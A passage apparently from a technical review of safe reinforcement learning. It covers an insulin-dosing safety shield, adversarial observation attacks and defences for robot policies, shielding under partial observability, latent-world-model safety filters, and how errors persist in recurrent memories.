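- From 60 to 80 mg/dL, it switches the forecast check off and leaves the decision to the policy. In this band, small amounts of noise had caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.
- At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely, pairs each with every possible meal size and forecasts glucose for the next two hours. It penalises any combination whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180.

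The penalty lowers an action's probability but does not rule it out, which is one reason the shield cannot compensate for a very poor policy. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%. The mildest penalty in the main experiments multiplies the weight of the dangerous dose by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067, which reduces its probability to 5.7%. If the policy had given the safe dose only 0.01%, the dangerous one would still have a probability of about 98.5%.

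The lower threshold of 80 comes with a theorem. Let $G_\tau$ be the true glucose at time $\tau$ and $\widehat G_\tau$ the forecast. Suppose that for any action,

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{\tau}\,\big(\widehat G_\tau - G_\tau\big) \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

where $\tau$ covers the next two hours. In words, the model rarely overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above $70 + \varepsilon$, then a permitted action keeps true glucose at or above 70 with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The proof is short: a forecast of at least 80 that is at most 10 too high implies a true value of at least 70.

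The guarantee against low glucose depends on how accurate the forecasts are. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10 mg/dL, roughly twice the model's typical error of 4.4. But a separate test found much larger average errors, including 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump, and 30.0 for children with type 1. The average exceeded 10 in five of the nine patient groups. These averages include underestimates, which don't endanger the guarantee. Even so, the theorem requires a limit on the largest overestimate in each two-hour window, and forecasts for children with type 1 diabetes probably exceed that limit often.

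The theorem also covers only one decision at a time, and a week contains 2,016 decisions. It does not apply when the policy selects a penalised action or when the forecast check is off.

Despite these gaps, the shield usually helped. The table shows the percentage-point change in time in range after Kwon and colleagues added the shield.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
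|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The largest gains, about 14 points, occurred only in type 2 diabetes with a pump. There, CPO with the shield reached a time in range of 95%, above the 87% that CPO averaged on the training patients without the shield. The shield may therefore improve control in general, in which case its gains do not measure how much of the generalisation gap it closes.

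A simpler shield with fixed rules prevented more low-glucose events than the forecasting shield but did worse overall. For CPO in type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules cut the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, while the forecasting shield cut it to 5.5%. But the fixed rules raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%, whereas the forecasting shield lowered it to 0.2%. A designer who cared only about low glucose might still prefer the fixed rules, which also took about a tenth of the computing time.

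Without a pump, the forecasting shield made glucose more variable for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, even though time in range rose. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) increased by 4.4 to 5.5 points. Kwon and colleagues suggest that rescue meals cause sudden rises in glucose. The event rates for PPO-Lag are consistent with this, as low-glucose events fell from 17.4% to 9.4% while high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

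In a further test that pooled all types of diabetes, the shield raised CPO's time in range by about the same amount whether patients followed every recommendation (3.5 points) or half of them (3.6 points).

The shield has no explicit estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so it uses the same 10 mg/dL margin whether the model predicts a patient's physiology well or badly. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. A margin that widened for unfamiliar patients would address the large errors for children, but the shield might then permit fewer actions.

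### What if the observations are wrong?

In the diabetes tests, the patients changed while the sensors worked much as they had in training. A separate line of research studies the reverse case, in which the environment stays the same and the observations are slightly wrong. It dates from 2022, when *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues) tested this case on six simulated robot tasks. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit or leaves a corridor. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that is partly outside the safe area. The safety limit was an expected cost of 5 per episode.

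At every step, Liu and colleagues changed each number in the observation by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, which was 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots. The robot's real position and speed stayed the same. In one test they drew the changes at random. In another, an attacker chose the false observation $\tilde s$ that led the policy $\pi$ to the action with the highest expected future cost:

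$$\tilde s = \arg\max_{\|\tilde s - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $s$ is the true state and $Q_c(s,a)$ estimates the cost that follows action $a$. The table gives the average cost per episode for policies trained with a Lagrangian method. The last column gives the cost under the same attack for policies that had also faced it during training.

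| Task | No change | Random noise | Attack | Attack, after training against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 3.0 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 2.2 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 1.4 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 0.9 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 1.9 |

Random noise pushed the cost above the limit in four of the six tasks, and the attack did so in all six. Staying well below the limit in normal operation did little to protect a policy. The Car-Run policy, for example, had a cost of 0.2 before the attack and 184 in a 200-step episode during it.

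The two columns are best read as a range. Most sensor faults are not designed to cause harm, so the attack overstates what an ordinary fault of the same size would do. Independent random noise may understate it, because its errors partly cancel from one step to the next. By contrast, a miscalibrated speed sensor that always reads slightly low would push a car towards speeding at every step.

High reward can hide such a failure. Liu and colleagues also tested an attack that used false observations chosen to maximise the robot's reward. In Car-Run, it raised the reward from 561 to 625 and the cost to 184, so someone monitoring only the reward would have seen an improvement. The best safe policy earns the most reward possible within the cost limit, so a robot that earns more than that must be breaking the limit. By contrast, an older attack designed to change the robot's actions as much as possible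 reduced the Car-Run reward to 501 and left the cost at almost zero.

Liu and colleagues also bound the damage from a single false observation. Suppose that a change of size $\epsilon$ in the observation changes the policy's action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$ in total variation. If the cost of a step is at most $C$, and $p$ is the highest probability with which any action leads to an unsafe state at the next step, then one false observation raises the expected discounted cost by at most

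$$2L\epsilon\, C\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, $C = 1$, $p = 0$ and the discount factor of 0.995 used in the experiments, this bound is 19.9. Like the bound for changed dynamics, it describes a worst case in which the agent never recovers. In practice, designers can use it to identify what they can control. A smoother policy, with a smaller $L$, reacts less to a false observation.

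### Can training make a policy resistant?

One defence is adversarial training, in which the agent learns while an attacker alters its observations. This brought the cost below the limit in all six tasks (last column of the table). Under the reward-raising attack, which the policies had not trained against, five of the six still exceeded the limit, with costs of 5.3 to 13.5. They also earned 10% to 56% less reward when not under attack.

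Training with random noise was much less effective. In Car-Run, it reduced the cost under random noise from 16.7 to 1.0, but the cost under the attack stayed at 184. Safety under random noise is therefore poor evidence that a policy can withstand worse errors.

The other main defence, which Liu and colleagues call SA-PPOL, penalises the policy during training for acting differently on true and altered observations. The penalty is meant to reduce $L$ directly. In their tests, SA-PPOL often left the cost above the limit, and some versions failed to learn the task at all.

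A more recent study, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), reached nearly the opposite ranking when it used a different attack on defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released. On Drone-Run, the undefended policy had an average cost of 65.6, while the adversarially trained ones had costs of 108 and 210. The smoothness penalty reduced the cost on every task where the policy still worked. Its best version lowered the cost from 96.8 to 0.8 on Car-Circle and from 65.6 to 0.0 on Drone-Run. However, the smoother policies earned less reward. On Drone-Run, reward without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553.

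The size of the attack may explain part of the disagreement. Fan and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.10 in this comparison, twice the range that Liu and colleagues describe for training the cars and four times the range for the drones. Adversarial training may protect only against errors about as large as those in training, in which case its safety would also depend on familiar conditions. The comparison used a single trained policy for each defence and task, so differences between training runs could also explain some of the disagreement.

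Driving more cautiously also helped. Fan and colleagues tested Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS, which drove more slowly than the standard policy and earned 7% to 15% less reward. These policies had zero cost under attacks of up to 0.10. At 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the standard policy. A physical safety margin, such as a lower speed, can therefore absorb errors up to a certain size.

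### What newer attacks add

Liu and colleagues' attacks require access to the policy and to estimates of its future cost. Fan and colleagues showed that an attack can work without either, using 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task environment. In a simulated driving task, their strongest attack raised the average cost from 0.01 to 11.9, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

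They also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Under attack, it left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without interference and all 5 runs with random noise of the same maximum size. The attack altered the numbers that the robot's software had computed from the camera image and motion sensors, so it represents a compromised computer more than a misleading scene in front of the camera. Still, the result shows that the vulnerability is not confined to simulators.

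Where several agents share a task, false observations given to some of them can endanger the whole group. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) derives an upper bound on the added cost. Part of this bound grows in proportion to the size of the observation errors and to the square of the number of affected agents. Actual harm may grow more slowly, and unaffected agents can sometimes compensate. In the paper's experiments, an attack that took this compensation into account raised the cost more than earlier attacks did, while largely preserving the reward.

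Newer defences mostly extend the same two ideas. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines attacked training inputs with smoothness penalties, then selects the policy that performs best under attack instead of the one with the highest ordinary reward. *TCRL* (2026) addresses errors that are correlated across time steps, which independent noise does not capture. It trains a network to estimate the worst-case safety cost, so training does not require building an attacker.

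Formal certificates are another option, but a safety certificate would need to put an upper bound on cost. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead guarantees a minimum level of performance, measured by reward, when the total size of the errors over an episode stays within a budget. Such a guarantee would hold during the reward-raising attack on Car-Run, even though the car broke its safety limit at almost every step.

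Liu and colleagues trained robot policies that have no memory, and Fan and colleagues reused several of them. Once a fault ends, a false observation can still affect these policies only through the position it left the robot in. A policy with recurrent memory can also carry the error forward in its memory. In the *POPGym Arcade* experiments, Wang and colleagues found that noise in a single past observation could persist in the memory state and alter the policy's actions much later. They measured changes in the agent's choices and value estimates, but not in safety cost.

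## What happens when the observations do not reveal the danger?

Liu and colleagues' attacks made the robots violate the safety limit by feeding them false observations. An agent can also cause harm when every sensor works correctly but none measures what makes the situation dangerous. Its options then depend on whether its internal state represents the missing quantity.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. With a known unknown, the agent cannot observe a quantity but keeps track of its possible values, as when an agent in the grid task works out which cells an unseen obstacle could occupy. With an unknown unknown, the agent's internal state does not represent the quantity. For example, a cooking robot with only a colour camera may have learned nothing that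 corresponds to temperature, in which case it cannot represent uncertainty about it.

### Allowing only what is safe in every possible state

Known unknowns permit a strict safeguard. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use a shield that keeps the set of all states consistent with the agent's history and allows only actions that are safe in every one of them. This set is a belief without its probabilities. If the set is $B$ and the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, the new set is

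$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s'\mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(o\mid s') > 0 \,\}.$$

In words, a state stays on the list if the agent could have got there and could have made this observation there.

Suppose a robot stands at a dark junction with a pit on either the left (state L) or the right (state R). The robot can move left, move right or use a sensor that either reports the pit's side correctly or gives no reading. At first the set of possible states is {L, R}. Moving left is fatal in L and moving right is fatal in R, so the shield blocks both moves and allows only the sensor. A report of "left" is possible only in L, so it reduces the set to {L}, and the shield then allows the robot to move right. If the sensor gives no reading, the set stays the same and the robot has to use the sensor again.

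The shield also has to look ahead. Suppose the sensor worked only from the corridor before the junction, and the robot could not step back after entering the junction. Entering would do no harm in itself, but the shield would have to block that step until the sensor had given a reading.

Carr and colleagues tested the method in six small grid worlds, with tasks such as reaching a goal among traps or avoiding moving robots. Without a shield, agents trained with a standard algorithm broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and 1,023 times after training. Agents with the shield never broke it. Agents that received the set of possible states as an extra input, but had no shield, were still unsafe because they had to learn by trial which actions were harmful.

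The shield also made learning faster in several tasks because episodes no longer ended in early crashes. In one maze of traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield and reached the goal after about 47 with it. When the researchers switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, violations returned, with 502 after training. When they phased it out instead, there were only 5. The policy had therefore learned some safe behavior, but only the shield guaranteed safety.

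### What the guarantee requires

The shield needs a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but it doesn't need their probabilities. If the shield only has to prevent harm, its model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it omits none that do. Carr and colleagues also use the shield to keep the agent out of dead ends, where it can no longer reach its goal. For that, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can happen, because a transition that exists only in the model could make a dead end look like a route to the goal.

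This gives the shield an advantage over the Lyapunov condition, which failed in the earlier example when the chance of a slip rose from 5% to 20%. A slip was already possible at 5%, so the shield's model stays correct and its guarantee still holds.

An obstacle that starts moving two cells at a time is different because the model may lack that transition. The set of possible states can then exclude the true state, and the shield may allow an action that is harmful in that state. A false reading can have the same effect. If the sensor at the junction wrongly reports "left", which looks like a normal reading, the set becomes {L} and the shield lets the robot walk into the pit on the right.

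### The cost of covering every possibility

If a designer adds the sensor's mistakes to the model, the shield never lets the robot leave the junction. Even if the sensor reports the wrong side only once in 1,000 times, either report is possible in either state, so the set of possible states remains {L, R} however often the robot checks. A probabilistic belief would assign 99.9% probability to the correct side after one correct report if both sides were equally likely at first.

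Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found the same problem when they tested this type of shield with unreliable perception. In a simulation of an aircraft that follows a runway centreline by camera, the shield could not guarantee safety from any set of states, so it blocked almost every run at the start. In a grid with 50 states but only three possible observations, 98% to 99% of runs got stuck because the shield allowed no action. The shield worked well in a pole-balancing task, where each observation nearly identified the state.

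Computing the shield is also difficult. An environment with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of states, which is about $10^{15}$ for 50 states, although the agent can usually reach only some of them. In a refuelling task with 344 states, Scarbro and Mangal could not compute the shield. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts, such as the quadrants of a grid, and computes a smaller shield for each. The paper reports that this handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could.

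To make the shield less restrictive, Scarbro and Mangal bring the probabilities back. They use labelled data to estimate a range for each of the sensor's error rates, then keep every belief consistent with those ranges. The shield allows an action if its probability of being safe is at least $\beta$ under all of these beliefs. The numbers from their two-state example also fit the junction. Suppose the probability that the pit is on the left is between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the sensor reports "left" with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state L and 0.2 to 0.4 in state R. After that report, the lowest and highest possible probabilities of L are

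$$\frac{0.4\times 0.7}{0.4\times 0.7+0.6\times 0.4}\approx 0.54 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.6\times 0.9}{0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.2}\approx 0.87 .$$

The robot may move right if $\beta$ is 0.5, but not if it is 0.6.

On the runway task, at the setting with the fewest failures, 25.5% of runs failed and 21.5% got stuck. This is clearly better than a shield that blocks nearly everything, but far from safe. The formal guarantee is also weak, because if each allowed action is safe with a probability of at least 0.95, the guaranteed chance of surviving 20 steps is only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The guarantee also assumes that the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, and a damaged camera could easily push them outside those ranges.

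### Hazards that the internal state leaves out

All these shields start from a list of states that a designer wrote. Many robots instead learn a world model from camera images. An encoder compresses each image into an internal state, often called the latent state, and a second network predicts how each action changes it. Kim and colleagues studied safety filters built on such models. A classifier estimates from the internal state whether the situation is safe, and the filter switches to a fallback action when the model predicts a failure. This design does not force the internal state to include temperature or any other quantity that the images do not show.

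They describe two ways such a filter can fail. In an estimation gap, the observations do not reveal whether the robot is currently violating the safety constraint. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it happens, but the robot cannot reliably predict it.

One experiment tested for an estimation gap by having a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. One filter used only colour images, while another also used an infrared camera. Over 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, but the colour-only filter failed to lift it in time in 85% of trials.

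The colour-only filter often intervened before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy left the pan where it was. In the filter's world model, lifting the pan could still appear to end in overheating, so lifting it offered little advantage over leaving it in place.

In a simulated version of the problem, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but colour images don't show that it has burned until it leaves. The fallback policy trained on colour images stopped inside the zone, where no burn could appear in the images, and the vehicle overheated. With infrared images, the policy drove out in time.

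In the prediction gap experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images show a spill clearly but not what is in the bottle beforehand. A touch sensor on the robot's finger gives some indication of whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle and the filter switched off, the colour-only model gave over half of the action sequences that caused spills a spill probability below 20%. The model with touch made this mistake once.

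Half of the training recordings used an empty bottle. A model that accounted for uncertainty about the contents should therefore have estimated the risk at about 50% for any tilt that would certainly empty a full bottle. The colour-only model's estimates were often much lower, so it had not simply averaged over the full and empty cases.

### Measuring what the observations reveal

Developers would like to find such gaps before a robot burns anything. Kim and colleagues propose a measure based on mutual information. Let $Y$ be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and $X$ the observation. Their score is

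$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the observation and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after it. A score of 0 means that the observation doesn't help at all, and 1 means that it settles the matter. To estimate it, they train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measure how well its probabilities match the labels. A better classifier might extract more, so the result estimates a lower bound.

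| Observation | Wax: score | Wax: accuracy | Rice: score | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) only | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

The wax results show why accuracy is a poor guide. If 90% of moments are safe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time but provides no information, so 87% accuracy doesn't show that a classifier is useful. The scores of 0.221 for colour and 0.801 for infrared show the problem much more clearly.

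For rice, colour images score 0.962 because they reveal a spill that has already happened, but the score does not reflect how poor they are as a basis for preventing one. Kim and colleagues run the world model forward for 16 steps and compare its predictions with what happened to detect prediction gaps. The overall results for rice still looked almost the same with and without touch, but where the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

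Both tests require safety labels, so neither can find a hazard that nobody has thought to label. In the wax task, the researchers already knew about the hazard and could measure it with an infrared camera, which supplied the labels.

### Two remedies and their cost in caution

The remedy for the estimation gap uses the infrared camera only during training. The world model receives colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images from its internal state. This cannot add information to the colour images, so the information score stayed low, at 0.15. But the model's predictions of how actions affect safety improved, and its fallback policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) also reports that extra information during training improves both safety and performance under partial observability.

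The filter had learned how to prevent overheating but still could not detect when overheating was close, so it intervened earlier than necessary. When the infrared brightness readings are converted to temperatures, it intervened at about 67°C on average, with a standard deviation of about 4°C. The filter with a working infrared camera intervened at about 71°C and varied by only 1.5°C.

To address the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues changed the filter's threshold instead of the model. They used conformal prediction on 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold at which the filter should let through about 12% of spill-causing actions. The colour-only filter had to intervene when the predicted spill probability reached 2%, while the filter with touch only had to at 24%.

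Both filters then allowed 14% of the pours from a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% and the colour-only filter only 18%. If full and empty bottles look the same before a spill, a filter that uses only images must treat them the same, so blocking most pours from full bottles means blocking most pours from empty ones. Calibration can make such a filter safer, but it can't help the filter distinguish full bottles from empty ones.

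### How much caution does an internal state force on a filter?

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a way to measure how many safe actions a filter must block when it cannot distinguish them from unsafe ones. They group recorded situations into cells, each containing similar internal states and similar actions. If a cell contains 99 safe actions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes a single decision per cell can block the unsafe action only by blocking the 99 safe ones too. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of all safe actions that fall in cells containing both safe and unsafe actions. This is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must block in order to block every unsafe action in the data.

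An experiment applied the measure to a simulated ball in a maze with a randomly placed obstacle. The obstacle was visible to the camera but absent from the ball's position and speed readings. The experiment compared three filters, each calibrated to let through about 2% of unsafe actions. One used the internal state of an ordinary world model, another used a world model trained partly on safety labels, and the third had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

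| Source of the filter's internal state | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions allowed, obstacle only | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without any filter, the robot's planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% when it used the separate encoder.

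The ordinary world model's encoder had discarded all information about the obstacle, which was visible in the images. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the obstacle was, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder got both right in 86% of pairs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that compression can remove what is needed to predict a hazard while keeping enough to reconstruct an image or earn a good average reward. A better encoder can fix this kind of loss, but the contents of the rice bottle were not visible in the images, so detecting them would require another sensor.

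An average over all unsafe actions can mislead, as the obstacle column shows. The filter on the ordinary world model met its target of letting through about 2% of unsafe actions overall, mostly because it could recognise danger from the walls, but it let through more than 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the obstacle.

The exact overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many groups of internal states, it fell to 84–86% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder. A trained filter can also distinguish situations within a cell, so the real filters blocked far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, though it comes from a single maze and a single world model.

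### Why a novelty alarm need not sound

A common safeguard raises an alarm when an observation is unlike the training data. The rice bottle would not trigger it, because training included both full and empty bottles, so an image of either is familiar. The hazard depends on the bottle's contents, which the image does not show. More images of the same kind would not reveal them, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for an agent with only a camera. Filters that respond to epistemic uncertainty could therefore also stay inactive.

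Monitoring the world model's prediction errors may not reveal the danger. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) demonstrate this in *Latent Safety Filters* with a cart that balances a pole on a track. The cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre, but the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. In two runs, the pole started in the same position, but one cart started at rest in the centre and the other started 1.5 metres to one side, already moving. The internal states, actions and prediction errors were identical throughout, yet the carts left the track at opposite ends, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8 seconds.

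If two runs produce the same internal states and actions, a monitor that receives only those must give the same output for both, even if it remembers the whole history. It therefore can't distinguish them when one is safe and the other is not, and the paper proves that such cases exist. The danger becomes impossible to guard against when the hidden quantity does not affect the internal state, grows over time and can make the situation arbitrarily unsafe. If the quantity instead settles down by itself, a wide enough safety margin can still protect the system.

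Low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has kept information about the hazard. In a further test with 60 small encoders, the researchers trained half of them to preserve the cart's position. They scored safety from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its edge, and estimated how much it could vary without a visible change in the encoder's internal state. The median estimate was 0.03 for the encoders trained to preserve position and 0.80 for the others, even though the first group had a slightly higher average prediction error (1.29 against 0.96).

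## What can one unfamiliar observation do to a policy with memory?

A memory can fail by keeping false information, as well as by leaving information out as the encoders in the pole-balancing example did. In tests on video games, one corrupted frame still changed a policy's top-ranked action 100 steps later. In simulated drone flights, a disturbed memory state caused extra collisions even when the drone's position and current observation were normal. Erasing the memory removes the error, but it also removes useful information.

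### How long does an error last?

The simplest recurrent memory is a single number,

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the new input and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old value that survives each step. If one bad observation adds an error of 1 and all later inputs stay the same, the error after $n$ steps is $a^n$. With $a = 0.99$, it is still 0.37 after 100 steps. With $a = 0.9$, it is about 0.00003.

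Useful information fades at the same rate as an error, so a smaller $a$ removes errors sooner but also shortens the memory. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) studies memories of almost this form, moving averages that give older observations exponentially less weight. In some environments, learning with them takes far fewer samples than learning with a fixed window. But an agent that has to remember a cue for 100 steps needs an $a$ near 0.99, and errors will then last just as long as the cue.

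A memory error matters only while it is large enough to change the action. Suppose the policy scores the safe action 0.1 higher than the next best action, and each unit of memory error reduces that lead by 0.5. The policy then chooses wrongly until the error falls below 0.2, which takes about 160 steps with $a = 0.99$ and 16 steps with $a = 0.9$.

A lasting fault does more damage because its errors add up. A sensor that adds an error of $e$ at every step eventually shifts the memory by $e/(1-a)$, which is $100e$ for $a = 0.99$ and $10e$ for $a = 0.9$.

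In a GRU, an unfamiliar observation can also erase what the memory already held. The update gate depends on the current input, so an unfamiliar input may produce a high gate value, and a value of 0.9 removes 90% of the old content in one step. That content stays lost even if the value that replaced it soon fades.

In a transformer, a bad observation's influence doesn't fade while the observation is in the window. With one layer, the influence ends when the observation leaves the window. More layers can extend it if the model stores each layer's results instead of recomputing them, because the second layer can use results that the first layer computed while the observation was still in the window. In such a model with four layers and a window of 50 steps, an observation can influence the output for up to about 200 steps.

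### Old frames that should not matter

This arithmetic shows how long an error could last, but a trained network might have learned to ignore old observations it doesn't need. Wang and colleagues tested this in *POPGym Arcade*, which has ten games, each in a fully observable and a partially observable version with the same rules. In the partially observable version of Breakout, for example, the ball is invisible while it moves down. They trained seven memory models, including a GRU, a transformer and a state-space model called the linear recurrent unit (LRU).

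In the fully observable versions, the current frame contains everything the agent needs. To see whether the networks used older frames anyway, Wang and colleagues measured how much a small change in each past frame would alter the current value estimates. For a frame $o_k$ and an estimate at step $t$, this sensitivity is

$$g_k = \sum_{a}\left\lVert\frac{\partial Q(\hat s_t,a)}{\partial o_k}\right\rVert ,$$

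where $\hat s_t$ is the output of the memory and $Q(\hat s_t,a)$ is the estimated future reward after action $a$. Their recall density shows how this sensitivity is spread over an episode. In simplified form, it is

$$D(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{g_{\tau t}}{\sum_{j=0}^{t} g_j}\right],$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 at the start of the episode to 1 at the current step. If three frames have sensitivities of 1, 1 and 2, their shares are 25%, 25% and 50%.

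In every fully observable game, frames from the first two-thirds of the episode substantially affected the value estimates. If a network relied only on the current frame, all its recall density would be at $\tau = 1$. Wang and colleagues call this effect value smearing, because the network spreads credit for future reward over irrelevant past frames. In one Battleship episode, the estimate at step 9 depended more on the "hit" markers in frames 2 and 4 than on the markers in the current frame. The networks also had a connection that bypassed the memory, so their design didn't force them to use old frames.

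Relying on an old frame makes the policy vulnerable to a fault in either that frame or the current one, though it does no harm when the two agree, as they usually do in training. Wang and colleagues also found that the memory models earned less reward on the fully observable games than a network without memory. They suggest value smearing as one possible cause but have not proved it.

### One noisy frame, and familiar frames out of order

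Spreading credit over many frames could in principle make a policy more robust, since each frame would matter less. Wang and colleagues tested this by recording episodes, altering the recordings and running the trained networks on them. They looked at each action's relative value (its estimated value minus the average over all actions) and at which action had the highest value.

The first test added noise to a single past frame. In policies with an LRU memory, this changed the relative values of the actions and sometimes the chosen action. In a pole-balancing game, the effect was still large enough to change the action 50 and 100 steps later. Policies with a GRU or a linear transformer (a variant with a recurrent state of fixed size) were also vulnerable, as were policies trained with other algorithms.

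The second test shuffled an episode's first few frames, and the action values still changed for an LRU in Battleship and Minesweeper and for a transformer in pole balancing. This rules out the explanation that a noisy frame does its damage in the part of the network that processes images. In Battleship, a perfect record of past shots would be the same in any order, so sensitivity to order is hard to justify as sound reasoning about a different history.

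These examples show that the effect occurs in several kinds of memory, but not how often it leads to harm, because the tests included no safety cost. The tests also used recorded episodes, so a changed choice could not alter what the agent saw next.

Wang and colleagues did not test world models, whose training to predict the next state might reduce the problem. As a partial check, they trained one network to predict only the immediate reward, and value smearing still occurred. They did not test language models either, although *PAIR* (2026) reports that errors in earlier turns become harder to detect from a language-model agent's hidden states as more turns follow.

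### Policies that stop consulting their memory

A policy can also fail because it has learned to ignore an accurate memory. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, illustrate this with a version of the T-Maze in which a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct. The agent earns 1 point for the correct goal and loses 1 for the wrong one, and it always knows its location.

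In an experiment by Suau and colleagues, a trained agent took an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. Its location then indicated which signal it had seen, so the policy could choose correctly from location alone. The researchers then added ice that pushed the agent off its path and onto the other one. An agent that relied on location now headed for the wrong goal. The signal was still available in its input, so a better memory would not have helped.

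They call this policy confounding, because the policy itself creates the misleading correlation. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the history that the agent uses, which here is its location. It is confounded if, for some action $a$,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same mismatch holds for the next state. The left side is the reward in situations that the policy normally reaches. The right side is the reward if something puts the agent in that location regardless of what happened before. At the green goal, the left side is always 1, because the agent only goes there after a green signal. The right side can be 1 or −1.

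The training data determine whether an agent picks up such a habit. The PPO algorithm, which trains only on episodes from the current policy, picked one up in all three mazes that Suau and colleagues tested. DQN, which also trains on stored experience from earlier policies, did not when it kept the last 100,000 steps, but its performance on the icy maze fell when it kept only the last 10,000.

More varied behaviour during training also helped. When random actions replaced 20% of its own, PPO still coped with the ice after it had settled on a policy. Adding random actions could fail, however, in a maze where the agent must collect a key before opening a door. The agent always started near the key in training, so it learned that being near the door meant having the key. The test placed it near the door without the key, a situation that random actions probably rarely produced in training.

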